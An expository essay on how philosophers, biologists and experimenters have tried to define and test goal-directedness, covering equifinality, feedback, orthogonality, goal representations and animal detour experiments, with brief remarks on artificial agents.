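# Equifinality and internal models as markers of goal-directedness in animals and machines

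## What does it mean to say that a system pursues a goal?

A system is goal-directed if it behaves so as to bring about a particular end. A migrating swallow seems to be goal-directed and a falling stone does not, and the question also arises for thermostats, growing embryos and computer programs. Researchers commonly look for two signs. One is equifinality, which means reaching the same end from different starting points or by different paths. The other is an internal model, which is an inner state or process that stands in for part of the world, or for the effects of actions, and that the system uses to select its behaviour. The two signs have separate histories, and either can occur without the other.

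### Filings, bubbles and frogs

William James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, completed in 1890, compared things that stop at an obstacle with things that get round it. Iron filings fly to a magnet and stick to it, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card indefinitely and never pass round its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if a wall is in the way, he climbs it or finds another route. James's second comparison is more exact because the bubbles and the frog in it face the same obstacle. Air bubbles blown into a pail of water rise to the surface, but under an inverted jar full of water they lodge against its closed end, although a short descent to the rim would free them. A live frog under the jar also swims straight up at first, but when the glass stops it, it searches around until it comes down past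 the rim and escapes.

James wrote that the filings follow a fixed path, which may or may not lead to the magnet depending on accident, whereas the lover has a fixed end and can vary the path without limit. He concluded that we recognise a mind by its pursuit of future ends and its choice of means to them. He also held that in intelligent agents the idea of the end not yet reached helps to determine what they do. An onlooker sees only the varying path and has to infer the idea. James's frog does not obviously need much of an idea of its end, since restless searching will eventually find the rim whether or not the frog has any notion of where the rim is.

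Physiologists had already tested that inference on mutilated frogs. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is then amputated, the frog will often wipe the spot with its left foot. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes, as James reports them, argued that no mere mechanism would do this. If the irritated skin set off the right leg as a trigger fires one barrel of a shotgun, then after the amputation the stump would wave in the air (which observers did sometimes see) and the left leg would not move. Friedrich Goltz reasoned the same way about frogs without their cerebral hemispheres, which could still find their way out from under a glass bell.

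James quoted these arguments to show that everyone relied on the same criterion, and he explicitly left open whether their conclusions followed. His next chapter gives reasons to doubt that they did. It describes a frog with only its spinal cord left switching feet in the same way. The stump moves uselessly, many frogs pause, and then the opposite foot moves quickly to the acid. The wiping movements were so regular that James compared them to those of a jumping-jack, a toy whose legs twitch when someone pulls its string. He also conceded that an outside observer who judged by how well means fit ends would have to attribute intelligence to reflexes as well as voluntary acts.

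The frog experiments therefore show that a spinal cord is enough for an animal to change the means it uses, but they do not settle the question of mind. They also suggest that overcoming one obstacle is weak evidence of goal-directedness. The same spinal frog, thrown on its back, lies there. It has an alternative way of wiping but no alternative way of getting up, so how many different obstacles a system can overcome matters at least as much as whether it overcomes the first one tried.

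### Where the word equifinality comes from

The term "equifinality" comes from embryology. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux killed one of the first two cells of a frog's egg with a hot needle and watched the survivor grow into half an embryo. This fitted the theory that each division of the egg gives each cell a different part of the plan for the body. Three years later Hans Driesch tried to repeat the result with sea urchins, an experiment he describes in *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism*, lectures he gave at Aberdeen in 1907. He shook the eggs at the two-cell stage until the cells separated or one of them died. At first each surviving cell divided like half an egg, forming a hemisphere of eight cells where a whole egg would have made sixteen cells. By evening, at about two hundred cells, the edge of the hemisphere had begun to bend inwards. By the next morning it had become a complete sphere,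 swimming in the dish, and it later developed into a small but whole larva.

Driesch had fully expected halves. He then showed that one of the first four cells could also form a whole organism. Next, he pressed eggs between glass plates so that eight cells lay side by side in a sheet instead of their normal two rings of four. Every nucleus now had different neighbours than usual, but the larvae still developed normally.

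Driesch applied the word itself to a different animal, the hydroid *Tubularia*, a small stalked relative of the jellyfish that regrows a lost head. The new head starts as two rings of tentacle buds. If the experimenter removes the outer ring, the animal may finish the remaining ring and add the missing part later, dissolve what it has made and begin again, or split the remaining ring into two. Driesch summed this up as "one starting-point, one end, but three different means and ways". He supposed that differences in age or metabolism would explain which route an animal took.

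Driesch's heading for these pages, printed in 1908, puts "Equifinality" in quotation marks, and its footnote refers to his own 1902 paper, so he very probably coined the term. He certainly used it before the Austrian biologist Ludwig Von Bertalanffy (1968), whose book *General System Theory* spread the word beyond biology. BCSSS's *Bertalanffy Publications alphanumerical*, a bibliography of Von Bertalanffy's writings, lists a 1940 German paper with the same title as the book's chapter that defines equifinality. Even if Von Bertalanffy was already using the term in that paper, Driesch had published it at least 32 years earlier.

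Von Bertalanffy also widened the meaning of equifinality. Driesch had used the term for reaching the same end from one start by several routes. Von Bertalanffy included different starts as well, with the sea-urchin larvae as his leading example. He added that equifinality led Driesch to vitalism, the doctrine that natural science cannot explain life. That is roughly right about the embryos, which Driesch used as a premise, but Driesch declined to treat equifinality by itself as a proof, calling that too easy a way to argue.

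Bertalanffy's own explanation needed no vital force. He distinguished closed systems, which he treated as isolated from their surroundings, from open ones, which take in and give off material all the time. In a closed vessel the final concentrations depend on what the chemist put in at the start. An open system can settle into a steady state, in which inflow and outflow balance, and there the starting amounts may cease to matter. His simplest case is a substance that flows in at a constant rate E and that a reaction uses up at a rate proportional to the quantity present, Q:

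dQ/dt = E − kQ

If the quantity at the start is Q₀, the solution is

Q(t) = E/k + (Q₀ − E/k)e^(−kt)

The last term shrinks towards zero over time, and Q₀ disappears with it. If 10 grams flow in each hour and k is 0.5 per hour, the tank settles at 20 grams whether it began with 5 or 100. Under Bertalanffy's more general definition, a system is equifinal in some of its quantities if their initial values can differ without changing the values they finally approach. A closed system cannot be equifinal in all its quantities, because something such as total mass stays constant, so changing its initial value also changes its final value.

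This resolves Driesch's mystery in principle, though Bertalanffy acknowledged that it doesn't explain how any particular embryo develops. It also weakens equifinality as a sign of goal-directedness, because the tank meets the definition and nobody thinks it is trying to hold 20 grams. Bertalanffy himself listed a flame alongside cells and organisms as an open system. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality*, a short dictionary entry, credits him with the view that equifinality separates organisms from physical devices, and adds that computer modelling has since made the distinction less clear.

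Later writers divide equifinality into two abilities. Plasticity is the ability to reach an end from many starting points or by many routes, as Romeo does. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course towards an end after being disturbed, as a thermostat does when someone opens a window. The philosopher Ernest Nagel considered both essential to goal-directedness and added a condition to exclude simple physical processes, such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

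### What an internal model adds

Two people find their usual road home closed. One knows the street plan and turns left, because that road leads round to the other side. The other turns at random until the house comes into view. Both get home by an unusual route, so both show equifinality, but only the first used an internal model. The difference would show up in how efficiently they get home and in what they do on hearing that a second road is closed too. Such a model may be as detailed as a map or much simpler.

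A goal representation is an inner state that stands for the end pursued, whereas an internal model represents how things are or what actions would do. Someone could use the same knowledge of the streets to get home or to reach the station, so having that knowledge is different from wanting to go to either place. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), a paper on purposeful behaviour in natural and artificial agents, draws the distinction within what it calls a world model, which has a descriptive part (what is) and a prescriptive part (what is desirable). In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, the representation of the current state and the function that assigns reward are separate components. The paper proposes that the two parts may instead emerge together from an agent's goal. If that is right for some agents, we should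 not expect to find the two parts stored separately inside them. The distinction is still worth keeping, because evidence that a system has a model of its surroundings is not yet evidence about whether it has a goal or what that goal is.

### Goals and functions

A trait's function, meaning what it is for, is easy to confuse with a goal. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha (2022) notes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Any sort of trait can have a function, but only activities and processes can have goals. When something has both, they usually seem to coincide. For example, saying that the function of a bird's dance is to attract mates is practically the same as saying that this is its goal.

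Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a behaviour's goal can differ from its function, using the example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of the day. The goal of this movement, he said, is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can establish with artificial lamps. He took its function to be keeping their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha agrees that goal and function can differ but thinks Wright got the biology wrong. Light is the main cue the plankton follow, but selection more likely favoured the movement for a benefit that correlates with light intensity, such as avoiding predators.

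Okasha also narrows the conclusion. Wright had said that a function might be either something that accompanies the goal or something that results from it. Okasha argues that if a behaviour produces its goal, and the goal in turn benefits survival, then reaching the goal raises fitness too. A biologist may just as well call reaching the goal the function, since picking one link of a causal chain as "the" function is partly a matter of convention. On this view, goal and function are clearly separate only where the goal and the benefit merely vary together, as light and safety do for the plankton. Claims about goals and claims about functions also need different evidence. An experiment with a lamp in a laboratory tank can show what the plankton hold steady, but not why holding it steady benefited their ancestors.

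### Two senses of "goal-directed"

Even with functions set aside, "goal-directed" has two meanings in the literature. In the implicit sense, behaviour is goal-directed if it converges on an end from a range of starting points and despite a range of disturbances, whatever produces the convergence. The explicit sense requires that the behaviour occur because the system represents the end.

Okasha traces the two uses to separate debates. In the second half of the twentieth century, Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr wanted an account that covered a salmon returning to its natal stream, a bacterium moving towards oxygen and the regulation of body temperature. Mayr thought these had an inherited program in common and Nagel disagreed, but neither required the salmon to have its stream in mind. Students of animal cognition call an action goal-directed only if it stems from states like beliefs and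 desires, so that the animal acts as it does because it represents the result.

A moth flying towards light is goal-directed by Mayr's and Nagel's standards. In the debate over animal cognition, the same flight is an example of hardwired instinct and doesn't count as goal-directed, unlike the behaviour of a rat that uses memory, learning and inference to find its way out of an intricate maze. Two writers may therefore disagree about whether the moth is goal-directed while agreeing about every fact of its behaviour.

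People, by contrast, can have a goal in the explicit sense without showing plasticity or persistence. When a first attempt fails, they sometimes try another way, but sometimes they give up, as when someone rings a friend once, gets no answer and goes to bed. Okasha uses such cases to argue against accounts based only on observable behaviour. Theorists count purposeful human behaviour as goal-directed, he argues, because a representation of the goal produces it, not because it looks much like temperature regulation.

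Okasha infers that if goal-directed processes form a real kind, the best candidate for what unites them is an inner representation of the goal that helps to bring it about. The representation need not be conscious. A system might hold an inner state that stands for the goal, compare it with its present state, and change the present state accordingly. But on this view, a tadpole's growth into a frog would be goal-directed only if its genes represent the adult form, which is far more contentious than saying that a rat represents food. Okasha allows that goal-directed processes may not form a real kind, and that they may share only the impression of purpose they make on us.

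Researchers who study artificial agents have inherited this division. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) write that some estimate goal-directedness from an agent's behaviour, while others look for goals in its internal states. They find technical and conceptual problems with both approaches and conclude, more sceptically than Okasha, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

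## Why does a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl not count?

An onlooker can check whether behaviour converges on an end, whatever produces the convergence, so it ought to be possible to turn this into a definition. Take a system that can begin in any state s from a certain range and can meet any disturbance d from another range. It makes some response r, which may depend on both. The system is equifinal with respect to an end state G if, for every such s and d,

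f(s, d, r(s, d)) = G

where f gives the state in which the system ends up. The formula needs one more clause, because a brick cemented to the floor also ends up in the same place whatever happens around it. The responses have to vary, and the variation has to matter, so that a response which leads to G in one case would lead somewhere else in another. The biologist E. S. Russell, whose rules for directed activity appear in The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, put the same idea in words: "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it".

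A marble in a bowl satisfies all of this. In a shallow bowl with radius of curvature R, a marble of mass m at a distance x from the centre is pulled back along the surface with a force of about mgx/R, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Someone can set the marble down anywhere inside the rim, or flick it while it is moving, and friction will still bring it to rest at the bottom. The pull also varies as the extra clause requires, since the rightward pull that returns a marble from the left side would drive a marble on the right side further up the wall.

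Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. Pendulums, marbles and many other things settle into a steady state and return to it after a disturbance. Ernest Nagel, whom Bedau quotes, objected that if all of them counted as goal-directed, the term would apply to "well nigh all processes" and would no longer distinguish anything. Careful wording doesn't solve the problem, because physics is easy to describe in terms of purposes. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* makes this point about extremal principles, according to which a body takes the path that minimizes a certain quantity (strictly, makes it stationary). A physicist who uses one can describe a thrown stone as if it had picked the best path available. The definition needs a condition that a torpedo or a thermostat meets and a marble does not.

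### Negative feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aeroplane would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purpose as narrowing the gap between the current state and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow then generalised this idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

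In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite correlation in space or time with another object or event. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague and use examples to clarify it. People design roulette wheels to have no purpose. A clock serves a purpose, but its hands are not moving towards any final condition. Someone can aim a gun or fire it at random, so hitting a target is not part of how the gun works. But they consider purpose intrinsic to a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism.

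The torpedo has this property because of negative feedback. The error, the angle between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the target, controls the rudder, which turns the torpedo to reduce the error. If the ship's noise comes from ten degrees to the left, the torpedo turns left until the noise comes from straight ahead. If the ship then moves, the rudder corrects the new error too.

The 1943 scheme excludes the marble before feedback becomes relevant. Rosenblueth and his co-authors first divide behaviour into active and passive, and they allow only active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, to be purposeful. The marble gets its energy from whoever lifted it up the side. The rule is right to exclude the marble, but it also wrongly excludes some goal-directed behaviour. One of their own examples of passive behaviour is the soaring flight of a bird, which controls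 energy that stays outside it. Under this rule, a gull that corrects for gusts as it soars back to its nest would be no more purposeful than a thrown stone.

The mathematics of feedback does not exclude the marble either. Suppose a heater gives out heat at the rate K(T* − T), where T* is the dial setting, T is the room temperature and K is a constant. The pull on the marble, −(mg/R)x, has the same form. Each is a constant multiplied by the error, with the sign that makes the error smaller. An engineer could not tell from the equations alone which one described a machine with a sensor. The physical difference is that the heater and the torpedo respond to signals. A ship's noise changes the angle of the torpedo's rudder while the torpedo's own motor drives it, whereas gravity moves the marble directly.

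Relying on signals also creates a problem. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet they also list purposeful behaviour without it. A snake striking at a frog, for example, moves too fast to use any new information about the frog once the strike has begun. The two statements are consistent if signals from before the strike count as feedback. But the list also includes a machine that someone has set to hit a lamp, although the machine cannot detect light. It is hard to see how that machine differs from an aimed gun.

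Ernst Mayr, who explained goal-directedness by an inherited program, had a different objection to feedback. According to Okasha, Mayr accepted that feedback often helps a process reach its end despite disturbances, but thought that it only improves precision and that the essential thing is the mechanism that starts the process.

### Plasticity, persistence and orthogonality

In 1953, the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite identified goal-directed behaviour by its plasticity rather than by the machinery that produces it, as Tugby explains in *The property of goal-directedness* (2024). Braithwaite called the range of surrounding conditions in which a behaviour reaches its goal its "variancy". A torpedo has a wide variancy because a crew can launch it from many places and it will still find the ship. A marble in a large bowl also has a wide variancy, which is a problem for Braithwaite's account.

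Persistence, the tendency to recover from disturbances, does not exclude the marble either. Nagel's favourite example of persistence was the water in mammalian blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If the animal drinks, the kidneys remove more water from the blood, and if it sweats, the muscles release more water into it. A marble also recovers when someone flicks it up the side of its bowl, because it rolls back to the bottom.

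G. Sommerhoff in 1950, and later Nagel, therefore added a requirement called orthogonality. They defined it differently, but both required that physical law not make the response inevitable, so that the same disturbance could have met with a different response. Sommerhoff compared a real chicken pecking at grain with a dummy. A single peck from each might look identical, but if someone moves the grain, only the real chicken adjusts its aim. Its pecking in the right place is informative because it could have pecked in the wrong place.

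Nagel illustrated his version of the test with the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. To apply the test, we first choose one quantity for the disturbance and another for the response, here the engine's speed and the spread of the arms. We then disconnect the governor and ask which pairs of values the laws of nature allow at any one moment. Nagel answered that any speed is compatible with any spread, so the two quantities are independent, or orthogonal. When we reconnect the governor, the spread follows the speed because of the way someone has joined the parts.

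Orthogonality means that the disturbance and the response could vary independently if nothing connected them. In a working system the response does depend on the disturbance, since a governor that ignored the engine's speed would be useless. But if the wire from a thermostat to its heater is cut, the room can be at 15 degrees with the heater either on or off. If the wire from a torpedo's sensor to its rudder is cut, the rudder can be at any angle when a ship is on the left. The marble has no such wire to cut, because once it lies two centimetres from the centre, its position on the slope determines how hard gravity pulls it back.

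Side by side, the conditions sort the three systems as follows.

| Condition | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat with its heater | Target-seeking torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasticity | Meets it | Meets it, within the heater's range | Meets it |
| Persistence | Meets it | Meets it, within the heater's range | Meets it |
| Supplies its own energy | Fails | Meets it, if the heater is part of the system | Meets it |
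| Control by an error signal | Fails, because gravity acts directly | Meets it | Meets it while it can detect the target |
| Orthogonality | Fails | Meets it | Meets it |

A thermostat meets all the conditions here. Anyone who thinks it has no goal must object to the whole approach, because tightening the conditions on behaviour will not exclude it.

Mayr drew the boundary elsewhere. He separated processes that merely follow the laws of nature, such as a rock falling or hot iron cooling, from those controlled by a built-in program. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, trace this distinction to his wish to avoid a conflict with determinism. Nagel replied, in Okasha's account, that the knee reflex runs on a program but intuitively has no goal. He added that Mayr's rule, applied consistently, would exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include.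 The 1943 paper had given the clock as an example of something without intrinsic purpose, so these writers disagreed even about which things a definition should count as goal-directed.

### Rubber bands, magnets and a broken bowl

Nagel's formulation left it unclear which quantities must be independent, so Bedau tried several readings. The first requires only that a goal-directed system depend on two independent variables of some kind. A pendulum hanging from a rubber band would then qualify, since the band's length changes with the temperature while gravity stays the same. The second requires two independent restoring forces, like the kidneys and muscles, which both regulate the blood. But a steel pendulum above a magnet also has two restoring forces, and it has no goal. The third requires the restoring forces to be coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the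 kidneys and muscles, because they respond to the blood and not to each other.

Requiring instead that the disturbance be independent of the response would, taken literally, exclude every goal-directed system in working order, because such systems match their response to the disturbance. Nagel's revised condition, which he illustrated with the governor, requires the two to be independent except for any balance the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that the marble's balance between push and pull also depends on how its system is put together, because if someone sliced off the bowl's sides, nothing would return the marble to the centre.

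This parallel is less exact than Bedau needs. An unhitched governor and its engine can still take any combination of values, but on the flat disc that is left of the bowl, the marble's pull towards the centre is zero at every position, so it does not vary freely. Bedau is still right that gravity alone does not determine the pull. It also depends on the bowl's shape, which is part of how the system is organised. Whether the marble fails the test therefore depends on whether we treat the bowl as fixed background or as a part we may alter, and we cannot decide that from orthogonality alone.

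Bedau's most elaborate pendulum has a rubber band, an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and a mechanism that makes the band's temperature depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. It is extremely complicated and still has no goal, which rules out complexity as the criterion for excluding marbles. The example is a weaker objection to Nagel, because neither the traffic nor the waterfall responds to the pendulum's position. A much simpler pendulum, with a sensor that registers its displacement and switches on a magnet on the opposite side, would work like the torpedo, and it would be harder to deny that it has a goal.

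Bedau concludes that no fact about a system's dynamics will solve the problem. He argues that the marble doesn't count because its return to the bottom has no value for anyone. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl, and a person who uses a marble and bowl to test whether a surface is stable. In both cases the marble rolls just as before, but it is now part of a goal-directed system because the creature or the person benefits.

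This explains why people describe organs and tools in terms of purposes, but it has the odd consequence that a thermostat stops being goal-directed once it benefits nobody, as when the owners of a house move away and leave the heating on. The thermostat still regulates the temperature in the same way, and we can still predict from its setting what it will do when a window blows open. If "goal-directed" is to help with such predictions, it has to describe something that remains when the benefit has gone.

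### Too many goals

Israel Scheffler raised a different objection in 1963. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. As far as anyone can see, its crouching fits the goal of catching a bird as well as the goal of catching a mouse. A theory that identifies goals by past successes has little evidence for choosing between them. The obvious repair is to say that the cat was after a mouse because it would have chased one if one had appeared. Scheffler replied that the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared, so the repair gives it the goal of getting cream, which it did not have when it crouched.

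Tugby shows how hard it is to state the "would have" exactly. Suppose that the cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner is ready to offer it salmon as soon as a mouse appears. Then the cat would not have caught the mouse, and the definition wrongly implies that it was never trying to. The definition can also attribute the wrong goal. Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that aims to kill its victims but consistently misjudges its strike and wounds them instead. Both what it does and what it would do suggest that its goal is to wound. Adding "unless some obstacle prevents it" to the definition doesn't solve the problem, because a complete list of obstacles would never end, and if "obstacle" means anything that prevents the outcome, the definition reduces to the claim that the outcome will occur unless it doesn't.

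An exact definition fails on these cases, but they are less damaging to a practical test. The cat also wants cream, but that doesn't explain why it is crouching at the hole. To find out, an experimenter could move the scent of mouse to another hole and see whether the cat follows it. Even without an exact definition, experiments like this can distinguish a cat waiting for a mouse from one waiting for a bird, because they test what the present behaviour depends on.

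Sometimes more than one goal fits a system's behaviour. A noisy decoy would draw off a torpedo that homes on sound, which shows that the torpedo is steering towards the noise and not towards ships as such. Its goal could be the noise, or it could be the ship, with the noise only a cue. Similarly, when a cat catches a mouse, eats it and is no longer hungry, any of these three outcomes could be called its goal. Okasha suspects that choosing one link in such a chain as "the" goal is partly conventional, as he had argued about functions.

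### Missed and missing goals

A system may also have a goal that it never reaches. Rosenblueth and his co-authors described a machine that steers towards a moving light but turns too far, receives a stronger correction the other way, overshoots by even more, and finally misses the light. They compared it with patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths, until the water spills. Their definition covers both cases because the error still controls the movement, even if it does so badly. Braithwaite's definition, at least in its simplest form, doesn't cover them because it identifies the goal by the outcomes that the behaviour achieves.

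The feedback definition has trouble when the goal doesn't exist and so can't provide a signal. Okasha's example is a salmon swimming towards its natal stream, which has dried up. The "would have" reply works better here than it did for the cat, because movements of this kind bring salmon home in years when the stream has water, and would have brought this one home too. A person who spends years trying to build a perpetual-motion machine is a harder case. The laws of nature make success impossible, so we can't identify her goal as something she would have achieved in other circumstances. It seems that we can say what she is trying to do only because she has an idea of it.

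### Two ways to keep a behavioural account

One way to keep the account purely causal is to set a stricter requirement for convergence. On the dynamical convergence view, the parts of a behaviour must work together to make the end more robust, meaning harder for a change in conditions to prevent. One unlucky salmon's failure is then little evidence against goal-directedness, because the claim concerns a range of conditions. The view can keep the orthogonality requirement to exclude the pendulum, and it makes no claim about what a system represents or what natural selection favoured. However, it cannot cover the goal of building a perpetual-motion machine, because such a machine is impossible. Anyone who holds the view must say that such goals belong only to the explicit sense of goal-directedness.

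Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, also treat a goal as something towards which behaviour converges, but only for a time. They require goal-directed behaviour to start in a way that ties the action to its goal, to compensate for disturbances or switch strategy, and to end appropriately, either in success or by giving up for a reason that makes sense given the goal. Someone who stops ringing a friend who doesn't answer can therefore still count as having pursued a goal. These conditions also give another reason to exclude the marble, which never adopts or abandons a goal.

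Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock, by contrast, count more systems as goal-directed. Their field theory follows Nagel in treating persistence and plasticity as the marks of goal-directedness, but it attributes them to a larger physical field that the system moves within and is guided by. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), a restatement of the theory, gives the example of a beetle that steers by polarised light. Under the theory, none of this requires intentions. Field theory explains the torpedo's behaviour by the sound that spreads out from the ship, rather than by the torpedo's circuits, as the 1943 account does. The torpedo can recover from almost any wrong turn because the sound can guide it wherever it goes.

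On this theory, the marble is goal-directed to a slight degree, with gravity as its field. Supporters accept this because they offer the theory as an empirical claim about how goal-directed systems work, not as a definition that one counterexample would refute. They can also say that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and McShea has helped devise numerical scores for it. Nagel's worry that the term would apply to nearly everything is much less serious if it applies to most things only weakly.

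Babcock and McShea regard the possibility of failure as part of what it means to have a goal. Most acorns never become oaks, and a lion that always caught its gazelle would not need to try. They argue that this kind of freedom is compatible with determinism, and compare it to helium atoms in a drifting balloon. The balloon determines roughly where the atoms are, but each atom can be anywhere inside, even if physical laws determine every collision. Similarly, a field can guide a thing without determining each step.

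Error is harder for field theory to explain. When a decoy draws off the torpedo, the field is leading it to the decoy, and the theory seems to give no reason to call this a mistake. Nothing in the sound around the torpedo makes the ship, rather than the decoy, its real target. The theory also has trouble explaining guidance by memory. Someone who crosses a dark room to a light switch is persistent and plastic, but no field spreads out from the switch to guide her. Supporters allow for fields inside an organism, and a memory might count as one, but then the explanation depends on an inner state rather than on the surroundings.

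### Does behaviour leave the goal open?

Okasha concludes that attempts to define goal-directedness by behaviour have failed. He argues that no version excludes the marble, picks out a single goal and also allows for goals that are missed or do not exist. He thinks these problems all arise because a process's actual behaviour leaves its goal heavily underdetermined. He grants that considering hypothetical behaviour may help but, based on experience with similar problems in philosophy, favours giving up the attempt and appealing directly to inner factors, such as the goal representation he prefers.

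The claim about actual behaviour is convincing. The cat's behaviour at the mousehole is consistent with several goals, and watching it for longer may not help if nothing comes out. The step from there to inner factors is weaker, because Okasha dismisses hypothetical behaviour in one sentence, based on what happened in other debates. Tugby's cases supply the missing argument, but they only count against defining goal-directedness in terms of hypothetical behaviour, and Tugby draws a different conclusion from them. He suggests that goal-directedness, like the fragility of a glass, may be a real property that explains what a system would do without being reducible to it. If so, experiments on what a system would do can still be good evidence of its goal, just as glasses breaking when dropped is good evidence that they are fragile.

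Inner states do settle some cases that behaviour leaves open. Imagine two cold houses with broken boilers. One thermostat is set to 18 degrees and the other to 22, and neither house gets above 10. Both thermostats call for heat all day, so nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour, but the dials show the different settings. A dial setting is also the kind of thing Okasha describes, since the device compares it with the actual temperature and acts on the result. If the salmon carried something similar, it would resolve the case of the dried-up stream.

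Tugby questions whether devices this simple can literally represent anything. Even if they can, the problem of too many goals returns in another form. Suppose that an engineer opens the torpedo and finds a circuit whose state matches the bearing of the loudest noise. The engineer can't tell from the wiring whether the circuit represents a ship, an engine or merely a loud noise. To find out, the engineer would have to play it different sounds, some from ships and some not, and see which way the rudder turns.

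## How do experimenters test whether an animal will find another way?

Experimenters usually use a detour test, in which they block the direct route to a goal and record whether the animal takes another. Leonard Hobhouse ran some of the first in the early twentieth century. He let dogs see their owner through a window when they could reach him only by going around through the door. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) reports that researchers have since used detour tests in at least 127 studies, covering at least 96 species.

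The results are hard to interpret. An animal may get round an obstacle by restless searching, as James's frog did, or it may know the way and still fail because it cannot turn away from food it can see.

### Köhler's fence

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler tested whether chimpanzees, dogs and hens would go round a wire fence to reach food. An animal normally heads straight for food it can see, and Köhler assumed that this takes no experience. But to go round a fence, the animal first has to move away from the food. He therefore thought that a detour, especially on the first attempt, could show insight, by which he meant that the animal had grasped the whole problem before it moved.

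The dogs and chimpanzees usually went round, whereas the hens often tried to go straight through the wire. Köhler also found differences between individuals of the same species, and later experimenters found that chicks only a few days old could make detours remarkably well, so the results don't simply rank the three species. The type of fence matters too. Chickens do worse with vertical bars than with horizontal ones, probably because a moving bird sees the food better between vertical bars. Herring gulls do worse with horizontal bars.

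Dogs also found the detour easier when the food was further away. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* recounts that when the food lay directly behind the wire, its "very nearness" kept a dog pushing against the fence. The way round was no harder to find when the food was close, so ignorance of the route is a poor explanation of the failure.

Köhler distinguished insight from luck by watching the path the animal took. An animal that has the solution reaches the food in one continuous movement, whereas one that succeeds by chance zigzags in front of the fence and moves smoothly only after it has rounded the end and seen the food from there. This criterion works best on a first attempt, because an animal that has practised the detour will also move smoothly.

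### Luck, guidance and habit

Suppose a hen bumps into the fence several times, gives up and wanders off. If she happens to reach the end of the fence, she sees the food with nothing in the way and runs to it. The psychologist Clark Hull explained how repeated trials could turn such accidents into a reliable detour without the animal ever working out the problem. Each failed attempt weakens the tendency to go straight ahead, until the tendency to take the indirect path is stronger.

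Experimenters therefore look at the first trial, or offer several routes of which only some lead to the goal. If half the routes work, a wandering animal will succeed half the time, so one success by one animal is weak evidence. Experimenters can also shape the barrier to prevent accidental success. *Too hot to reason*, an experiment on guppies, used a transparent barrier with small opaque sides to stop a fish from slipping round it while trying to swim through.

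The sight or smell of the goal can also guide an animal step by step, so it doesn't need to remember where the goal is. To prevent this, some designs let the animal see the goal only at the start. In one test, octopuses saw food behind a barrier, then entered an opaque corridor and had to choose between two openings at the far end. They chose correctly about three times out of four. In another design, chicks saw the goal through a barrier, then had to turn away from it and enter one of four compartments, two of which led to the goal.

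Even this does not establish that the chicks remembered where the goal was. Researchers repeated the experiment with robots that had no map and no stored position for the goal, and 22 of 24 chose a correct compartment, similar to the chicks' performance. The robots used feedback from their sensors and the physical layout of the enclosure. As Kabadayi and colleagues note, this shows that the task is possible without a representation of the goal's position, but not how chicks do it.

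Earlier training creates a different problem. Over a century ago, Edward Thorndike found that chickens that had used a detour 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shortcut he later opened. Their detour had become a habit, which an observer who arrived late in the training could have mistaken for a solution. Closing a familiar route can also reveal the effect of training. After dogs have repeatedly used a gap in a barrier, closing it makes their detours worse, whereas dingoes go round as efficiently as before.

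Finally, an animal may know the way round but fail to hold back from the direct approach. Many species get round an opaque barrier more easily than an otherwise identical transparent one, even though the transparent one lets them see more. In the cylinder task, the experimenter first trains an animal to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then switches to a transparent one. An animal that bumps into the front of the transparent tube has already shown that it can reach in from the end, so its error looks like a failure of restraint. However, an animal that has never encountered glass or clear plastic may not know that it is solid, so experimenters who want to measure restraint should give animals that experience first.

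### Changing the movements instead of the path

An animal that runs a maze correctly may have learned where to go, or a chain of movements in which the feeling of each step triggers the next. In 1930, D. A. Macfarlane tested the second possibility by training rats to swim through a flooded maze, then adding a floor so that they had to wade. The rats still took the right turns, even though wading uses the legs differently from swimming and a memorised series of strokes would have been of little use.

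Macfarlane left the correct path open, so a rat could pass his test, whether it swam or waded, by learning to turn left at one corner and right at the next, without knowing what to do if he closed a corridor. Edward Tolman tested whether rats knew other paths by closing a route they had learned. But a rat that takes a second corridor can walk along it exactly as it walked along the first, so its success does not show that it could get there by another kind of movement.

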